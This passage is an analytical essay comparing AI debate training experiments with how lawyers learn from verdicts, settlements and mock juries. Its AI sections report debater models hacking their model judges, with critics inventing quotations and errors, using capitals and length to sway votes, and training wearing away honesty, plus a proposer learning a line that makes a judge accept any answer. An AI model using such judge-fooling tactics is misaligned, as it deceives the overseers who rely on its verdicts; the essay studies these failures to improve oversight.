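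The team also repeated some runs with only a fifth of the training problems. The policy then did worse on new problems, and its mathematical skill dropped much more than its ability to persuade the judge. A tactic that persuades the judge on one problem tends to work on the next, but a correct method may not carry over. A trick for fooling the judge therefore resembles the pattern F of Judge Y, which earns reward on every question.

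### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues give the critic the role of a defence attorney and accept that it may lie in that role. A harder attack is a stronger test of the proposer's answer. The comparison fits the critic's one-sidedness better than its freedom to lie, because a lawyer may not knowingly make false statements to a court.

The critics fell short of even this ideal. They found real mistakes, but they also wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Late in training, they had two main strategies. One was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, which often convinced the judge. The other was to object that the problem was ambiguous, for example about whether its numbers were real or complex. This objection sometimes won a few of the eight votes but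 seldom a majority.

The prompt made little difference. In the default version, the team told the critic that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so. Later it rarely conceded anything, and it ended up with the same habits as a critic told only to make the strongest case against the solution. A critic loses most of its reward when it confirms a correct solution, so training removed the behaviour the team had requested. On the third yardstick, optimizing for verdicts did push the policy away from honesty.

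This critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long texts, and proposal accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

The critic's success could easily stop the proposer from learning. If the judge rejects nearly every answer, correct answers get hardly more reward than wrong ones and J approaches zero. That alone should leave accuracy unchanged, so the collapse needs a further cause, which the team doesn't identify. The proposer and critic share weights, so intensive training in bluffing may have damaged the policy's mathematical ability. Or long critiques may have worked better against careful solutions, which contain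 more to attack.

The team acknowledges that a word limit is a crude remedy. It also cuts off a critic who needs three paragraphs to explain a subtle error. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though proposal accuracy held up. So the method may work only within a fairly narrow range of limits, and nobody knows whether the right limit for competition problems would suit a research paper or a bridge design.

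A less restrictive option is to let the proposer rebut the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to respond in under fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Training went wrong fastest without a critic. Adding a critic helped, and adding both a critic and a rebuttal helped most. With the rebuttal, proposal accuracy came close to the level reached under the normal judge with only a critic. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

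The debaters' arguments to this weaker judge were often disgraceful. When there was no rebuttal, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When rebuttals were allowed, the proposer answered in capitals and accused the critic in turn, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides. This fits the argument that skills cancel when both sides have them, although both sides clearly also used more empty rhetoric.

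In another test, the team froze the proposer and based the critic's reward on the correct answers. In one version, the critic was rewarded for correctly saying whether the solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In another, it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. So the critic can learn to tell good solutions from bad ones more easily than it can learn to persuade the judge. The judge's verdicts may be too erratic for the critic to learn what works, or the judge may be too slow to revise its initial assessment. Either problem would weaken the premise that judges take notice when an opponent exposes an error.

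### How a worse judge can train a better proposer

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with another team's project from about the same time. That project used the same basic design with open models (30-billion-parameter Qwen debaters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge) and an easier set of competition problems. Both versions of the debate raised proposal accuracy above the level the proposer reached without a critic, but not to the level reached by training on correct answers. In the longer version, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected correct solutions.

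The critic had learned to sway the judge with harsh language. It would call any solution incomplete and short of the standard of a proof, even when the solution had no errors. In the longer version, where the critic spoke twice and had the last word, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then reverse itself when the proposer could no longer answer. The same decline was slower and milder when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

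A judge can get worse at deciding cases and still produce a better proposer. Suppose 60% of the proposer's answers are right early in training and 75% are right later. Suppose also that the judge has changed by then, because either the critic or the proposer has learned to exploit it.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Judge accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 20% | 86% | 0.70 |
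| Later, critic has hacked the judge | 30% | 2% | 47% | 0.28 |
| Later, proposer has hacked the judge | 99% | 90% | 77% | 0.09 |

After the critic's hack, the verdicts are less accurate than coin flips. The judge rejects 70% of right answers, and a court that rejected that share of valid claims would be a scandal. But a right answer is still fifteen times as likely to win as a wrong one, so an extra percentage point of accuracy still raises the proposer's average reward. After the proposer's hack, the judge looks much more accurate, but being right earns the proposer less than a third as much extra reward as it does after the critic's hack.

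Reinforcement learning compares answers with one another, so if the critic attacks every solution in the same hysterical tone, much of the lost reward cancels out. A trick by the proposer doesn't cancel, because on any given problem some of its solutions contain the trick and others don't, and training favours the ones that do. The proposer's trick also ends up in the finished product, while the critic's can get there only through the shared weights. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, makes the general point in a 2026 post that proposal accuracy can rise even if judge accuracy doesn't, as long as the verdicts remain informative on average.

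Kenton and colleagues found further evidence that judge performance and proposal accuracy can diverge. They told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer and the critic to talk the judge into the wrong verdict, then trained both as usual with the weakened judge. After about a fifth of the training steps, the proposer had learned to ignore its instruction and solve the problems, presumably because that was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. Judge performance was worse than in the normal debates, but proposal accuracy peaked at roughly the same level. The team calls this a mild stress test, since a prompt is easier to train away than a habit acquired in earlier training.

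There must be a limit to how bad the judge can become. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic dominated and proposal accuracy collapsed, whereas in the Qwen project accuracy rose despite the critic. The Qwen project capped each turn at 768 tokens, which may have worked as a loose word limit. Its runs lasted only around 100 steps, so its proposals might have become less accurate with more training. The project also used a single random seed, and its team had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems before training, which left less room to improve.

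### Whether the critic has to be trained

In the argument for debate, the opponent improves along with the debater. If a fixed critic worked just as well, developers could avoid most of the trouble with spurious critiques, because a critic that isn't being trained wouldn't learn to make them. The two studies on this question had different results.

Arcadia Alignment replaced training with best-of-n selection, which is cheaper and lets the experimenter optimize each role separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 50,000 replies per question, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open model scored each debate by the probability it assigned to "yes, the solution is correct".

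The team could then calculate the effect of selection without writing anything new. Rank the N solutions by score, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. If someone draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best, the solution with rank r survives with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats this solution, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw is worse. With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. The same formula with the ranking reversed describes a critic who picks the most damaging of m critiques. The calculation starts with the critic, then scores each solution against it, and then selects among the solutions. As n and m grow, it approaches the ideal game, in which the proposer looks for the answer that survives the worst possible critique.

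The 28 questions were programming problems, formal proofs in the language Lean, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. They were chosen so that Sonnet usually failed, but not always.

Without a critic, selecting programs by the judge's score made them more convincing and less often correct. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so even a weak judge can be good enough on some tasks. Adding a critic reversed the damage on the programming problems and reduced it on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on the programs and puzzles but worsened them on Lean. When given extra thinking time instead of a debate, the solver did worse on the programs and puzzles but better on Lean.

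Optimizing the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference to proposal accuracy on average. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually because it computed a case in which the program failed. It made things worse on one problem, where even the best critique lacked a working counterexample, so selection could only favour critiques that sounded good.

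In one of the successes, the judge correctly rejected a program because of an incorrect calculation. The program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, with the conclusion that the formula happened to be right in this case, and left the judge leaning slightly towards the program. The strongest critique gave 4, described as a definitive counterexample, and the judge's confidence in the program dropped to zero. The correct number is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first neighbour and then, on average, four more to reach the other.

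Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debate runs with a frozen critic did about as badly as the baseline with no critic, or worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. They give no figures for these runs, so the result is hard to assess.

The difference most likely comes from the amount of optimization. By the formula for best-of-n selection, choosing the best of 20 solutions moves a policy only about 2 nats from its starting point, and it treats each question separately. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further and can teach it to use one trick on every question. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together amount to a larger frozen judge. Over thousands of episodes, the proposer can learn what this critic overlooks, while the critic learns nothing. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of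 reward will eventually find its flaws. Arcadia Alignment warns that training the critic may begin to help only after the proposer has learned to beat the untrained one, and Arcadia's solutions hadn't reached that point.

Averaging may also matter. The "ordinary" critic in the best-of-n experiment was the average over all the critiques of a solution, so one bad critique could hardly affect the result. A follow-up analysis in the discussion of the post found that this averaging accounted for most of the benefit, and that picking the most damaging critique added little except on programs with a rebuttal. In the DeepMind runs, each solution received only one critique, so a frozen critic that is helpful only on average would have given the proposer a much noisier reward.

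The critics may also have differed in ability. Sonnet 4.6 was considerably stronger than its judges. Kenton and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues don't say which models they used as frozen critics, and if those models were no better than the judge, they would have had little to contribute.

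These explanations lead to different predictions. If the amount of optimization matters more, a frozen critic should protect a policy early in a long run and fail later, and starting to train the critic at that point should restore accuracy. If averaging matters more, a frozen critic that writes ten critiques of each solution should do clearly better from the start than one that writes only one. Neither experiment would need new methods, though both would be expensive.

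### Training a prover against an estimator

Prover-estimator debate, designed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is supposed to deal with flaws that nobody can find, and it has proofs about its equilibria. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with it, using reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks whose answers can be checked. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, the models either found degenerate strategies that exploited weaknesses of the estimator or settled into equilibria in which their moves revealed nothing useful.

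Their diagnosis is that a good equilibrium may exist that gradient-based training can't find. This is plausible because the proofs assume an estimator that responds well to whatever the prover does. The prover earns its reward from the estimator's mistakes, so if the estimator learns too slowly, the prover can keep earning reward from errors unrelated to the truth of its answer, much as the proposer in the DeepMind baseline exploited the judge's errors.

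It is less clear how much the result counts against the original design. In Guan and Hou's game, provers compete and an estimator evaluates them. In the design of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator is the prover's opponent, and a person judges the final claim. An estimator that serves as the judge is exposed to judge hacking like any other judge. The failure still matters for any debate design that relies on an equilibrium proof, since Kenton and colleagues also had to add a restriction, the word limit, that the theory of debate doesn't mention.

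### Checkable answers, model judges and few runs

All the recent experiments used tasks with answers that a program or an answer key can check. The experimenters needed such tasks to measure proposal accuracy, but debate is meant for questions where no such check exists. Results on mathematics may overstate how well debate works, because a critic who finds a wrong step can show it to the judge, who can redo the calculation. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one when the question is whether a research plan is sensible or a summary is fair.

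Mathematics may instead have made debate look worse in one respect, because Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. The answer may still be right by luck even if the critic exposes a faulty step, so the judge has to solve the problem to be sure. Ruling on the faulty step alone would be easier, and closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind, where the judge only has to check one small claim.

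The judges in these runs were language models, usually closely related to the debaters or of the same general kind. A person may not share a weak model's bias towards long critiques or capital letters, but will have other weaknesses. If developers use one generation of models to train the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect, a weaker Gemini judging a stronger one is a fairly realistic test. But it provides little evidence about which tricks would work on human judges.

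The experiments are also small. The main comparison uses seven runs, plus one with correct answers. The best-of-n study uses 28 questions, including ten in programming, where the judge hacking was clearest. Repeating the DeepMind experiment with matched learning rates would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models with a small judge, then evaluating them with a much stronger judge not used in training. This would expose tricks that work only on the small judge, but not those that exploit weaknesses both judges share. Training could encourage these tricks too, because it rewards debaters for exploiting any weakness in the small judge.

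## How verdicts shape lawyers' careers and skills

Unlike a reward in debate training, a court's verdict changes lawyers only through how people respond to it. Clients may hire the lawyers who win and firms may promote them, so persuasive lawyers argue a larger share of cases. Lawyers may also learn from their results what persuades judges, and argue differently next time. Both effects depend on how many verdicts a lawyer gets and how much each one reveals about the lawyer.

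### How few disputes reach a verdict

Galanter (2004) found in *The Vanishing Trial* that 11.5% of civil cases in American federal courts ended in a trial in 1962, but only 1.8% did in 2002. He told the US Senate in 2005 that the number of trials had fallen by 60% since the mid-1980s, although the number of lawyers had been growing for a generation.

The share of federal civil cases reaching trial has continued to fall, from 4.3% in 1990 to 1.1% in 2015 and 0.4% in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In the year to 30 September 2025, federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* lists 1,681 that reached trial, 1,182 of them before a jury. That is slightly more trials than in 2020, but the share fell because the courts closed about 50% more cases. Some of these cases settled after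 the trial had begun, so there were fewer verdicts than trials.

Criminal lawyers see more trials, but not many more. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied the public defenders of Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Public defenders are salaried lawyers who represent defendants too poor to hire their own. A defender there may well close over a hundred felony cases a year, but far fewer than 5% of felony cases go to trial. That means fewer than five trials a year, or fewer than a hundred in twenty years. Fifty is a reasonable guess for a career, though some specialists will have many more.

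Even lawyers who expect a trial usually don't get one. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Of the 481 cases that ended in time for the study, 31% went to trial, 59% settled out of court, and the rest ended in other ways, such as dismissal.

Judges also get less trial practice than they used to. *So What?* (2004) reports that the average federal judge had 39 trials in 1963 and a third as many in 2002. An AI debater can receive more verdicts than that in a few seconds of training.

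### Why the cases that go to trial are close

The few disputes that reach trial are also unusual. Smith and MacQueen write in *Going, Going, But Not Quite Gone* (2017) that trials typically happen only in the most intractable disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984).

Suppose a city sues a builder for W dollars over a defective bridge. The city thinks it will win with probability p₁, while the builder puts the city's chances at p₂. A trial would cost the city c₁ and the builder c₂. The city will accept any settlement above p₁W − c₁, and the builder will pay anything up to p₂W + c₂. There is a sum that suits both unless

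p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂)/W

If a million dollars is at stake and each side would spend $150,000 to try the case, they will go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. That rarely happens when the evidence is clear, because both estimates are then near 0% or both near 100%. It happens when the evidence is near the threshold for winning, because a small difference in how the two sides read an inspection report can then move an estimate from 35% to 70%.

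So the cases that go to trial are mostly close ones. If the two sides have equal amounts at stake and judge the evidence fairly accurately, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, whatever share they would have won if every dispute had gone to trial. But if a manufacturer has more at stake than the plaintiff, because it fears that one defeat will bring a hundred more claims, it will settle its weaker cases and win most of the trials it fights.

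Win rates at trial are a poor guide to a lawyer's skill because clear cases tend to settle. A lawyer might take on 100 disputes, of which 45 are clear winners, 45 are clear losers and 10 are close. She settles the clear ones and wins five of her ten trials. A better lawyer with the same clients finds more evidence, so he has 50 clear winners, 40 clear losers and 10 close cases. He also wins five of his ten trials. His clients do better, but the improvement is in the settlements, which are usually confidential.

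Overconfidence also sends cases to trial. In the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, lawyers for civil plaintiffs and lawyers for civil defendants both put their chances of reaching their minimum goal at 65% on average. They weren't opponents in the same cases, and a settlement can sometimes meet both sides' goals. But if two opposing lawyers were each 65% sure of winning outright, their estimates of the plaintiff's chances would differ by 30 points, which is enough to put the bridge dispute at the threshold between settlement and trial. If the case is tried, the losing lawyer may learn only that it should have settled.

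In debate training, by contrast, the developer chooses the questions, and the debaters can't avoid a verdict on the easy ones by settling. The policy receives verdicts on clear cases as well as close ones, so its win rate is a much fairer measure of its ability than a lawyer's is.

### How much the lawyer matters

Clients and firms can select for persuasive skill only if lawyers differ in it. Those differences are hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other. Strong cases may go to famous lawyers, who then look better than they are. The best evidence comes from places that assign lawyers more or less at random.

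In Clark County, team leaders assign public defenders to hearing dates months in advance, before anyone knows which defendants will appear. Abrams and Yoon compared 76 defenders across 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005. Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for defendants whose lawyer was at the 90th percentile of ability than for those whose lawyer was at the 10th. The gap in sentence length is unclear, because the article gives it as 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 months in the results.

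If the 14-point gap comes from the lawyers' raw averages, some of it may be luck. Abrams and Yoon's test for differences between lawyers gave an F-statistic of about 2.5, where chance alone would give a value near 1. Very roughly, this implies that 60% of the variance between lawyers reflected real differences. The true gap would then be about 11 points, and the standard deviation of lawyers' skill would be about 4 points.

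Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in the working paper *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, found smaller differences in a Texas county where private lawyers take turns representing poor defendants. They studied 180 lawyers and 20,895 misdemeanour charges, 53% of which were dismissed. A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of a dismissal by 2.4 percentage points. This estimate does correct for luck, by moving each lawyer's results towards the average, with larger adjustments for lawyers who had fewer cases.

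The largest effects come from comparing types of lawyer. Since 1993, Philadelphia has assigned every fifth poor murder defendant to its public defenders and the rest to private lawyers appointed by a judge. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used cases from 1994 to 2005 and found that the public defenders lowered the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. The total number of charges on which defendants were found guilty didn't change, so the public defenders presumably helped by getting convictions for less serious crimes. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different kinds of lawyer in the same case, and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%.

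Rhetoric probably explains little of the Philadelphia result. The defenders there work in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses, while an appointed lawyer has to ask a judge for the money. Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges and lawyers, who gave institutional reasons why appointed lawyers prepared less well. In Las Vegas, where so few cases go to trial, much of a lawyer's skill must consist of bargaining with prosecutors. These studies show that lawyers affect outcomes a great deal, but not that they do it by exploiting the weaknesses of judges and juries.

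They also show that the differences are hard to see from outside. Anderson and Heaton estimated far smaller effects when they analysed the Philadelphia cases with older methods that ignore the random assignment. A defendant's family comparing the two kinds of lawyer by their results would have missed most of the difference.

### Clients who look for winners

A client choosing a lawyer may know of a few past results, usually from the lawyer, friends or the news. Suppose instead that clients had a public record of every lawyer's trials, and that all lawyers got equally difficult cases.

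As an illustration, let each lawyer have 50 trials, with an average win rate of 50%, and let true skill vary between lawyers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That is slightly more than the Las Vegas figures suggest. The formula that Mikdash and colleagues use to correct for luck gives the share of the variation in records that reflects skill:

σ² / (σ² + v/N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of skill, N is the number of trials, and v is the variance of a single verdict. At even odds, one verdict has a standard deviation of 50 points, so v = 2,500. With σ = 5 and N = 50, skill's share is 25/(25 + 50), or one third, and the rest is luck.

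Suppose a client chooses the lawyer with the best record among 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation of records is √75, or about 8.7 points, so the top lawyer has won about 78% of trials, 28 points above average. Only a third of that lead comes from skill, so the client can expect an advantage of about 9 points. If clients could see skill directly, the best lawyer would offer an advantage of 16 points. With 10 trials per lawyer instead of 50, skill would account for only one-eleventh of the top lawyer's lead, and the client could expect an advantage of only 5 points.

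Choosing a lawyer this way is best-of-n selection, and the lost points are an ordinary regressional Goodhart effect. A 9-point advantage is still well worth paying for, so clients who hire winners do favour whatever wins verdicts, including tricks. In practice the selection is weaker than in the illustration, because no such public record exists. Most civil cases settle privately, and because close cases are the ones selected for trial, a trial record would show only part of a lawyer's skill.

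Lawyers also need to show overconfidence to attract and keep clients, according to earlier researchers quoted by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues. A confident manner may therefore bring in work whether or not it helps lawyers win in court, and clients would then be selecting lawyers for their ability to persuade clients.

Even if clients always hired the best lawyer, a winning style would spread slowly, because hiring that lawyer doesn't make any other lawyer better and one lawyer can take only a limited number of cases. In debate training, by contrast, a winning critique changes every copy of the policy at once.

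### Promotion inside firms

Partners know more about their firm's lawyers than clients do. They read drafts, watch negotiations, hear from clients and know what the confidential settlements were worth. But they rarely have a clean verdict to judge a lawyer by. Several lawyers often work on the same case, and Abrams and Yoon point out that outsiders probably can't tell who contributed what, though the lawyers themselves may know. Published rankings compare whole firms by revenue or profit per partner, which depend on much more than winning.

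Promotions are also infrequent. A lawyer may become a partner once in a career, after years of work that included few trials or none. If the decision depends on revenue, reliability and client relationships, verdicts influence it only indirectly. A spectacular win may help a career, but a firm that promoted people based on one or two jury verdicts would mostly be rewarding luck.

Some evidence may point to selection within an organization. In Las Vegas, the clients of defenders with ten more years in the office received sentences that were 1.2 months (17%) shorter on average. Abrams and Yoon warn that weaker lawyers may have been more likely to leave. That would make experience look more valuable than it is, but it would also mean that the office was gradually selecting better lawyers. The opposite is also possible, since the most able defenders may leave for better-paid work.

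Lawyers can get less feedback as they become more senior. Many firms hold regular meetings to review cases, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend these meetings as a source of independent opinion. They add that senior partners, who include many of the most overconfident lawyers, may not usually have anyone review their judgement.

### What lawyers learn from their own results

Suppose a lawyer wonders whether burying the jury in technical detail helps. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, tricks of this kind moved people's choices by 8.6 percentage points on average. As an illustration, take a trick that raises a lawyer's win rate by that amount from about 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the lawyer needs the following number of trials with the trick, and as many without it:

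n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.086² ≈ 530

At 50 trials per career, the experiment would take 21 careers. If a lawyer used the trick in 25 trials and avoided it in 25, the measured difference would have a standard error of 14 points. In about 27% of such careers, the trick would seem harmful.

With 100,000 episodes of debate training, half with the trick and half without, the standard error is

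√(2 × 0.25 / 50,000) ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. The longest runs of Egashira and colleagues involved even more answers than that. The calculation flatters the training algorithm a little, because it assumes that the trick is the only thing that differs between the two halves. In a real run, thousands of features vary at once, and the reward doesn't identify the sentence that won the debate. But the algorithm doesn't need to test a hypothesis either. It only has to push the weights in a direction that is right on average.

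Lawyers do not have to wait for statistical proof, and they get feedback besides verdicts. The forecasting study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues gives some idea of how well they use this feedback. Each lawyer named a minimum goal for the chosen case, such as an acquittal or a certain sum of money, and estimated the chance of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned again after the case ended.

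On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance, and 57% of them reached their goal. The errors were largest at the extremes. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded about 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Those who put their chances at 45% or less estimated 27% on average and succeeded 48% of the time.

Experienced lawyers did not make better forecasts than less experienced ones, though they should have if lawyers learned from their results. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were 63% confident of reaching their goals and reached them 55% of the time, compared with 65% and 57% for those with less experience. Both groups were equally overconfident when they felt sure of success.

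One reason may be that lawyers remember their results as better than they were. When the researchers asked lawyers whether they had reached their goals, without reminding them what those goals were, 66% said yes. Of the 208 who had fallen short, two thirds were pleased with the outcome. Training a policy doesn't depend on memory like this, because the score goes straight into the update.

Lawyers may also learn little about their own technique from a defeat if they attribute it to other causes. Before the outcome was known, the researchers asked many of them why they might fail. The first reason they gave concerned the facts of the case 37.5% of the time, and the judge or jury 24.8%. Only 3.2% of first reasons concerned the skill, preparation or experience of either side's lawyer. These answers may have been realistic, though, since the facts usually do matter more than the advocate.

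The study measured forecasting, and a lawyer could become more persuasive without forecasting any better. The results on sentences in Las Vegas are more relevant, but it's unclear what the experienced defenders had learned. Their clients were 3.7 percentage points less likely to plead guilty to the original charge for every ten years of experience, so part of their advantage probably came from better plea bargains. In Texas, Mikdash and colleagues found that the better lawyers had fewer years of experience, although in a separate test experience had no effect on the chance of a dismissal. Veterans who still take misdemeanour appointments may never have found more attractive work, whereas Las Vegas defenders who stay may be committed to the job.

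All these studies compare different lawyers with different amounts of experience. None follows the same lawyers for twenty years, which would be needed to separate learning from the effects of who stays. The clearest hint that frequent feedback helps comes from a study of Dutch criminal lawyers cited by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues. Lawyers who handled many cases a year in one field made better forecasts. Years of practice alone did not improve forecasts in that study either.

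### What a lawyer can get out of one case

A good objection to comparing 50 trials with 100,000 episodes is that lawyers learn from more than the verdict. They can read the transcript, ask the judge what went wrong, watch better lawyers and think about why an argument failed, while a policy trained on verdicts gets only a number.

Information theory gives a rough idea of the difference. A verdict at even odds carries at most one bit of information, and a reward based on eight votes carries at most about 3.2 bits, because it has nine possible values. At one bit per verdict, 100,000 verdicts provide up to 100,000 bits, and a lawyer's 50 trials provide up to 50. To make up the difference, the lawyer would have to learn 2,000 times as much from each trial as the verdict alone provides. This is conceivable, because a court's written reasons can run to hundreds of pages. But in a case like the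 one in Genoa, most of those pages will concern cables, inspections and the duties of particular managers, and only a small part would help a lawyer persuade the next court.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues partly support the objection. They call judgments and jury verdicts "very blunt instruments" for improving a lawyer's forecasts, and recommend asking opposing counsel and judges for their views, or studying recordings. Lawyers also get many decisions short of a verdict. George and Yoon, in *The Visible Trial*, examined federal cases from 1980 to 2019 and argue that the focus on vanishing trials obscures how often judges resolve disputes through other rulings and assessments. In 2025, federal courts ended 346,705 civil cases with some action by the court, about 200 for every case that reached trial. The count includes routine orders as well as contested rulings, so it overstates the useful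 feedback, but litigators clearly hear from judges far more often than they go to trial.

A single case can change an organization. Nevada charged Roberto Miranda with murder in 1982, and he was sentenced to death after an inexperienced public defender represented him. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction in 1996 because of his lawyer's failings, and Miranda sued. Clark County then commissioned a study of the defenders' office, which led to a training programme, a separate team for death penalty cases and the random assignment that Abrams and Yoon later used. Nobody could have derived those reforms from one verdict by any statistical method. People had to investigate what had happened, and the process took about twenty years.

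Reasoning has the greatest advantage when people can say what persuaded them. If a juror tells a lawyer that nobody understood the engineer's evidence, the lawyer doesn't need 530 trials to conclude that the next engineer should speak more plainly. The advantage is smaller for tricks, because most people in Liu and colleagues' experiment couldn't say which side had used one. A lawyer who interviewed them would get confident explanations that left out the trick.

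Young lawyers who copy a famous advocate's pauses, gestures and choice of words face a similar problem. If a third of the advocate's record is due to skill, much of what they copy may have had nothing to do with winning. Pooling results from many lawyers would help, but only if somebody recorded which tactics each had used.

Before its first debate, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human argument, including books on advocacy. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, didn't have to invent the accusation of a "catastrophic" flaw. Developers can also give a model more than a score, as El and Zou did when they trained one to predict simulated customers' comments. Reading and imitation therefore give lawyers less of an advantage than the objection assumes.

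Lawyers still learn more from each case, but mainly about tactics that make sense to them. A lawyer might work out that a jury distrusts experts who charge high fees, because the reason for that distrust is obvious. The same lawyer would probably struggle to discover something like pattern F, the closing line that made Judge Y accept any answer. Nothing in the transcript explains why the line works, so a sensible person who saw it succeed once would put that down to chance, but a training algorithm reinforces it anyway.

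## Where human advocates do optimize against their judges

A lawyer who tries 50 cases in a career can't learn much from verdicts alone, but the profession as a whole tries thousands. Lawyers also publish their methods, teach them at seminars, and pay consultants to test arguments on people who resemble jurors. This shared learning is an objection to the claim that the parallel between courts and debate training is weak because each lawyer sees so few verdicts.

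If a trick's effect takes 1,060 trials to detect, one lawyer would need 21 careers to detect it. The whole profession could in theory do so within a year, because American federal courts alone hold more civil jury trials than that annually, but nobody records which lawyers used which tricks. An experimenter can avoid this problem by recruiting 1,060 people, showing half of them a version of the case with the trick and the other half a version without it, and asking everyone for a verdict. At $10 a person, this would cost $10,600, much less than a major trial.

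### Rehearsing in front of a model jury

Law firms run smaller tests of this kind as mock trials. They recruit people from the area where the real trial will take place, summarize both sides' arguments, and watch the mock jurors deliberate. CLM, an American association for people who manage insurance claims and lawsuits, describes a study in which each mock juror first filled in a verdict form as a "jury of one" and rated their anger at both sides on a four-point scale.

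Real verdicts are often too scarce to help lawyers who have to put a price on an injury. JD Supra's *Damages* explains that few similar cases in the same area reach a verdict, so these lawyers often rely on anecdotes and instinct. It recommends research with mock jurors as a better guide.

A mock jury stands in for the real one, much as the reward predictor in the 2018 debate proposal stands in for human judges. The lawyer tries several arguments on it and keeps the most successful, which is best-of-n selection with a small n. Suppose a lawyer tests four themes for a case, each on 36 mock jurors, and the true share of jurors each theme wins over has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across themes. With 36 jurors per theme, chance adds error with a standard deviation of about 8.3 points. The best-scoring theme would beat the average by about 10 points in the test, but 2.7 of those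 points would be real. With 400 jurors per theme, it would lead by 5.8 points, of which 4.6 would be real.

Using more mock jurors doesn't correct for systematic differences between them and real jurors. Mock jurors hear a shortened case and know that nobody will go to prison or pay damages because of their decision. A theme may do well in rehearsal because of these differences.

Lawyers can also draw on decades of research. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries published between 1955 and 1999. The definitions of key legal terms, the choice of possible verdicts and the structure of the trial were among the factors that consistently affected decisions. A lawyer can ask the court for a favourable definition but can't impose one, so part of this knowledge is hard to exploit.

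It is much less clear whether mock trials help lawyers win real ones. No published study seems to compare verdicts in similar cases with and without a rehearsal. Such a study would be difficult, because clients with more money and more at stake are more likely to pay for a mock trial, and a bad result in rehearsal may lead them to settle. Most of the claims that mock trials help come from firms that sell them. For instance, Courtroom Sciences' *Determining the ideal counter-damage number* describes four mock juries that all awarded more after deliberating than their members had favoured on average beforehand. The company says two of the awards would have risen further if the defence had not proposed a lower figure, but four juries are too few to rule out chance.

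### High damages demands

The history of one tactic shows how far this kind of testing can go. American juries often decide how much money an injured plaintiff should receive, including noneconomic damages for harms without a bill, such as pain. Jurors have little to base such a figure on, so the number the plaintiff's lawyer asks for can pull their award towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

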